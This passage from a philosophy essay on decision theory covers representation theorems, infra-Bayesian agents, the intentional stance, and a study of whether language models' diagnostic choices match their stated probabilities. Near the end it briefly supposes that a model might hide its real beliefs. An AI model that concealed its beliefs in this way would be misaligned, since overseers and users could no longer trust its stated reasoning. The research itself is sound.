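Suppose the robot knows that the charging point works 70% of the time and is worth 8 when it does. It also knows that the technician has left a battery worth 10 in one of two corridors, but has no hypothesis about how he chose. The charging point has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. Each corridor has a worst-case value of 0, so the robot goes to the charging point. It doesn't need a model of the technician, or of the technician's model of the robot, so its hypotheses can be much smaller than the world.

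This way of choosing violates independence, one of the classical axioms, as does the similar rule that protected Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer. No single probability function can therefore represent the robot's preferences. In 2021 Kosoy extended the approach to hypotheses about which computations the physical world is running, including the agent's own. Wyeth and Hutter count this extension, called infra-Bayesian physicalism, among the more extreme departures from AIXI.

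## What a representation shows about the system it represents

The models in the last section use an agent's beliefs and values to predict what it will do. Representation theorems instead start from an agent's preferences and derive probability and utility functions that fit them, but the agent may have formed those preferences without using these functions.

In an example from Meacham and Weisberg, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and thinks a certain plan will do so, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, because it derives them from his preferences alone.

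### Zynda's construction

Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) points out that preferences that fit a probability function also fit beliefs that break the probability axioms, if we also change the decision rule. It concludes that the theorems support probabilism only if we simply assume the expected utility framework.

Suppose the delivery robot's credence that the lift is working is 0.6. The short corridor is worth 10 if the lift works and 0 if it doesn't, and the long corridor is worth 5 either way. The expected utilities are 6 and 5, so the robot prefers the short corridor.

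A second robot has degrees of belief that run from 1 for an impossible proposition to 10 for a certain one. Each equals 9*p* + 1, where *p* is the first robot's credence. It therefore believes "the lift is working" to degree 6.4 and "the lift is broken" to degree 4.6. These add up to 11, although certainty is only 10. To evaluate an act, this robot multiplies the utility in each case by its degree of belief, subtracts the utility, and adds up the results:

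- Short corridor: (6.4 × 10 − 10) + (4.6 × 0 − 0) = 54.
- Long corridor: (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45.

Both values are nine times the first robot's expected utilities, and the same is true of every other act, so the two robots have identical preferences. This doesn't contradict Savage's uniqueness result, which concerns only *probability* functions. Bolker's theorem usually doesn't even determine a unique probability function.

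*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* adds further examples, including one based on attitudes to risk. Suppose a third robot's credences are the squares of the first robot's, so it gives 0.36 to the lift working and 0.16 to its being broken. It values an act by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by the square root of its credence in doing at least that well. The short corridor is then worth 0 + √0.36 × 10 = 6, and the long one is still worth 5. This robot has little confidence in either possibility, but it gives good outcomes more weight than its credence in them.

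### Hájek's mirror images

In *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?*, Hájek finds the same weakness in four arguments for probabilism, which are based on Dutch books, representation theorems, accuracy, and calibration (the match between credences and frequencies). Each relies on a theorem to show that something is wrong with an agent whose credences are not probabilities. He argues that each theorem has a mirror image that supports the opposite conclusion equally well.

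A representation theorem has a mirror image, by which any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms can be represented as having non-probabilistic beliefs. If the original theorem showed that rational credences must be probabilities, this one would show that they must not be. The Dutch book theorem also has a mirror image, which concerns the sure gain discussed earlier, and Hájek answers it by having agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. For representation theorems, the obvious reason to favour the probabilistic representation is that expected utility is the correct decision rule, but the theorem was supposed to help establish that.

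One might object that Zynda's second robot has the same beliefs as the first on a different scale. Hájek replies that probabilism is defined by Kolmogorov's axioms, which Zynda's function violates. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* rejects this reply, because credences are states of an agent and several numerical functions may describe the same state. The same is true of length. Two one-metre planks laid end to end measure two metres. If we instead record each length as 10 to the power of its length in metres, each plank measures 10 and the pair measures 100. We now multiply the planks' numbers instead of adding them, but the planks are the same.

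On this view, two decision theories differ only in notation if we can translate each credence and each utility separately, by fixed rules, and always get the same preferences. Zynda's example meets this condition, but the third robot does not, because its attitude to risk is an extra component that the first robot lacks. State-dependent utilities do not meet it either, because how we translate the utilities depends on the agent's credences. If this is right, Zynda's example does not undermine probabilism, but the other two still show that different psychologies can produce the same preferences.

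The test doesn't always determine how we should describe a physical system. Suppose a robot stores the number 0.36, and a circuit takes the square root before the robot uses the result to choose. The robot's choices fit the description that it has a credence of 0.36 and a taste for risk, but they also fit the description that the number and the circuit together store a credence of 0.6.

### Can preferences define beliefs?

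We can infer an agent's real attitudes from a representation only if we also assume that the representation is accurate. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is unjustified if it is an empirical claim and uninteresting if it is a definition.

The premise conflicts with the evidence if it is a claim about real people. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Psychologists have also found that people reliably violate the theorems' axioms, and that rival theories predict their choices better. We could restrict the premise to agents that satisfy all the axioms, but nobody has observed such agents, so we have no evidence about their minds.

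We could instead define an agent's credences and utilities as whatever the theorem assigns. Anyone who has credences in this sense maximizes expected utility by definition, so it is pointless to say that they should. Under this definition, people who violate the axioms have no credences.

Some philosophers accept a view close to this definition. Patrick Maher regards attributions of probability and utility as "a device for interpreting a person's preferences", and Zynda agrees. They can say that the Holmes story is impossible, because if all Holmes's choices fit his old beliefs, nothing would make it true that he has Moriarty's beliefs. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (Neth 2023) makes the approach less demanding, with a theorem that ascribes probabilities to partly irrational agents.

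Meacham and Weisberg answer that beliefs are connected to much besides preference, including perception, memory and emotion. Many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk. An interpreter who took this wider evidence into account might discover what had happened to Holmes, but then the theorem would no longer identify his beliefs.

Zynda also proposed that the only real features of an agent's beliefs are those that all the rival representations share. Many readers take this to mean that only the ordering of the beliefs is real, so an agent can think A more likely than B, but not *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of the difference helps explain behaviour. We hardly need to think before betting that 2 + 2 = 4 rather than that George W. Bush is an alien, but we might hesitate between betting that Bush is an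 alien and betting that Dick Cheney is.

David Christensen tried to avoid the premise about accuracy by using the norm that if you are more confident in B than in A, you should prefer to stake a prize on B. Meacham and Weisberg show that this norm and the axioms on preference don't together require probabilistic credences, as they were supposed to, because any function that ranks propositions in the same order as probabilistic credences also satisfies the norm. For example, replacing each credence *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2 preserves the order but turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 8.

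### Decision theory without representation theorems

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, derives what an agent should prefer from its probabilities and utilities, reversing the order used in representation theorems. The derivation starts with a dominance principle and extends it with rules about when an agent should be indifferent. If an agent should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, it should prefer A to C.

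For example, suppose act A yields 3 if a fair coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, while act B yields 0 on heads and 2 on tails. Neither act dominates the other. But because the coin is fair, the agent should be indifferent between B and an act that yields 2 on heads and 0 on tails. A dominates that act, so the agent should prefer A to B.

Easwaran checks at each stage that no new requirement contradicts an earlier one. With some natural assumptions, the method yields every preference that expected utility theory requires. People who think the common choices in Allais's example are rational can change one assumption without rebuilding the theory. The method can also leave some options incomparable, such as a life in the army and a life in the priesthood.

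This approach suits a robot that already stores credences and utilities, because it doesn't need infinitely many preferences to determine them. However, the approach gives no reason for the credences to be probabilities. Easwaran would take that reason from accuracy arguments such as Joyce's, which have problems when a credence affects the facts.

### Choosing the states to fit the behaviour

An observer who sees only a system's behaviour has even less evidence, because the states in Savage's theory aren't visible either. Grabiszewski (2016), in *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory*, argues that if an agent's choices don't fit expected utility with one list of states, we should check whether they fit with another.

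Suppose the robot would rather win a charge if a fair coin lands heads than if the lift is working, and would also rather win it on heads than if the lift is broken. If the lift must be either working or broken, no probability function fits these preferences, because the credences in "working" and "broken" would both have to be below 1/2 but sum to 1. But perhaps the robot suspects that the technician won't pay out on bets about the lift. We can then use three states: only the bet on "working" pays, only the bet on "broken" pays, or neither does. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the robot maximizes expected utility.

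We can nearly always find a list of states on which an agent's preferences maximize expected utility. According to Blume and colleagues, Grabiszewski showed that such a list exists whenever preferences among a finite set of Savage's acts are complete, transitive and monotonic. Monotonic means, roughly, that better consequences make an act better. Blume and colleagues conclude that the theory has little empirical content until we say what the states and consequences mean. An experiment that seems to refute expected utility may show only that the experimenter misdescribed the problem.

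### Goals and beliefs of a stochastic process

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) starts from behaviour instead of preferences. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. In the paper's model, at each step a system receives one of finitely many sensor values and produces one of finitely many actions, possibly at random. An observer knows the system's whole policy, meaning how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs.

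To interpret the system, the observer imagines a "teleo-environment", a world that receives the system's actions and returns sensor values, along with a success signal that the system can't see. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once in that world. The imagined world represents both what the system believes and what it wants, and it need not resemble the real one.

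Every system has a permissible interpretation, because every policy is optimal in a world where success is impossible. An interpretation is more informative if the system's policy is the only optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that a system has such an interpretation exactly when it is deterministic. If choosing at random between two actions is optimal, always choosing one of them is just as good, so the random policy can't be the only optimal one.

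This uniqueness runs in the opposite direction from that in Savage's theorem, where the preferences determine the probabilities. Here, the interpretation determines the behaviour, but many other interpretations may fit the same behaviour.

The result about deterministic systems can fail if memory is limited. Suppose a robot has to turn at the second of two identical doors but can't remember whether it has passed one. If it always turns, it turns at the first door, and if it never turns, it passes the second. Its best policy is to turn with probability 1/2 at each door, which succeeds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of the time. An observer who sees a robot act at random therefore has to decide whether it is indifferent or is compensating for limited memory.

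The attributed beliefs also change in an unexpected way. Suppose we interpret the robot as giving equal credence to two worlds, one where a delivery attempt succeeds 80% of the time and one where it succeeds 20% of the time. The robot makes an attempt and gets no feedback. Ordinary conditionalization leaves both credences at 0.5. But the robot needs only one success, so its later actions matter only if the attempt failed. We can therefore interpret it as assuming failure, which lowers its credence in the first world to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering". They show that there is always another permissible interpretation in which the system updates in the ordinary way, so its behaviour doesn't settle how it updates. If memory is limited, an interpretation in which the system updates by value-laden filtering may not be available.

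The framework assumes a clean boundary between the system and its environment, like the screen and controller through which Alexei plays his video game. It can't model a technician who reads or rewrites the robot's program.

### Measuring beliefs and choices in language models

Language models can state their beliefs as well as make choices, so researchers can compare the two. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2025: GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models diagnosed heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children, with 200 cases for each task and five repetitions. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same evidence and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

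Yamin and colleagues assumed only that a near-rational agent tends to choose acts with higher expected utility, with some randomness. Two testable conditions follow from this, without any assumption about how much the model valued each result.

The stated probability should reflect all the information the model has that is relevant to its choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 30 of them have it. If 20 of the 40 patients it diagnoses with the disease are ill, compared with 10 of the other 60, its choices reflect information that its stated probabilities leave out. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of this condition, though mostly by small amounts. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama.

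As the model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices should also shift towards acts that are better if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this condition, six were consistent with a weaker version, and one, Llama on the fever task, violated it.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities were coherent. If a model thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two test results, and gives the disease a probability of 10% after one and 40% after the other, it should give the disease a probability of 25% before seeing the result. The models were usually much less consistent than a statistical model trained on the true frequencies. Those that did well on the tests of their choices didn't necessarily do well on this one, so an agent's choices can follow its stated beliefs even if those beliefs break the probability axioms.

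A model that passed both tests of choice would behave like some near-rational agent that really held the stated beliefs. As Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, the model might still be hiding its real beliefs. The tests also assume that utility can depend on the act and the patient's condition, but not on the evidence in the case notes. Without this assumption, any behaviour would fit the stated beliefs, because we could say that the model values doing whatever it does in each case.

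The study doesn't test whether the models' preferences are complete or transitive. Deferring doesn't reveal a gap in a model's preferences, because it counts as a third act with its own downside. Forcing the model to choose wouldn't reveal one either. A better test would be to improve one option slightly, as when a dollar is added to the Fabergé egg.

Transitivity is easier to test. Meacham and Weisberg cite experiments from the early 1970s by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, in which people reversed their preferences. For example, someone may choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but value the first gamble at $4 and the second at $5. If she is indifferent between each gamble and its price, her preferences form a cycle. A language model might produce a single cycle by chance, so researchers would have to ask it each question many times in fresh conversations.

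Grabiszewski's result assumes transitivity, so a new list of states can't explain away a stable cycle of preferences. A finer description of the options might explain it, for instance if the agent values a gamble differently when selling it than when choosing it. No finite set of questions can test Savage's fine division or Bolker's atomless algebra, because they require infinitely many events or propositions. If a model's preferences formed a cycle, we would still need an argument such as the money pump to show that the cycle was a mistake.
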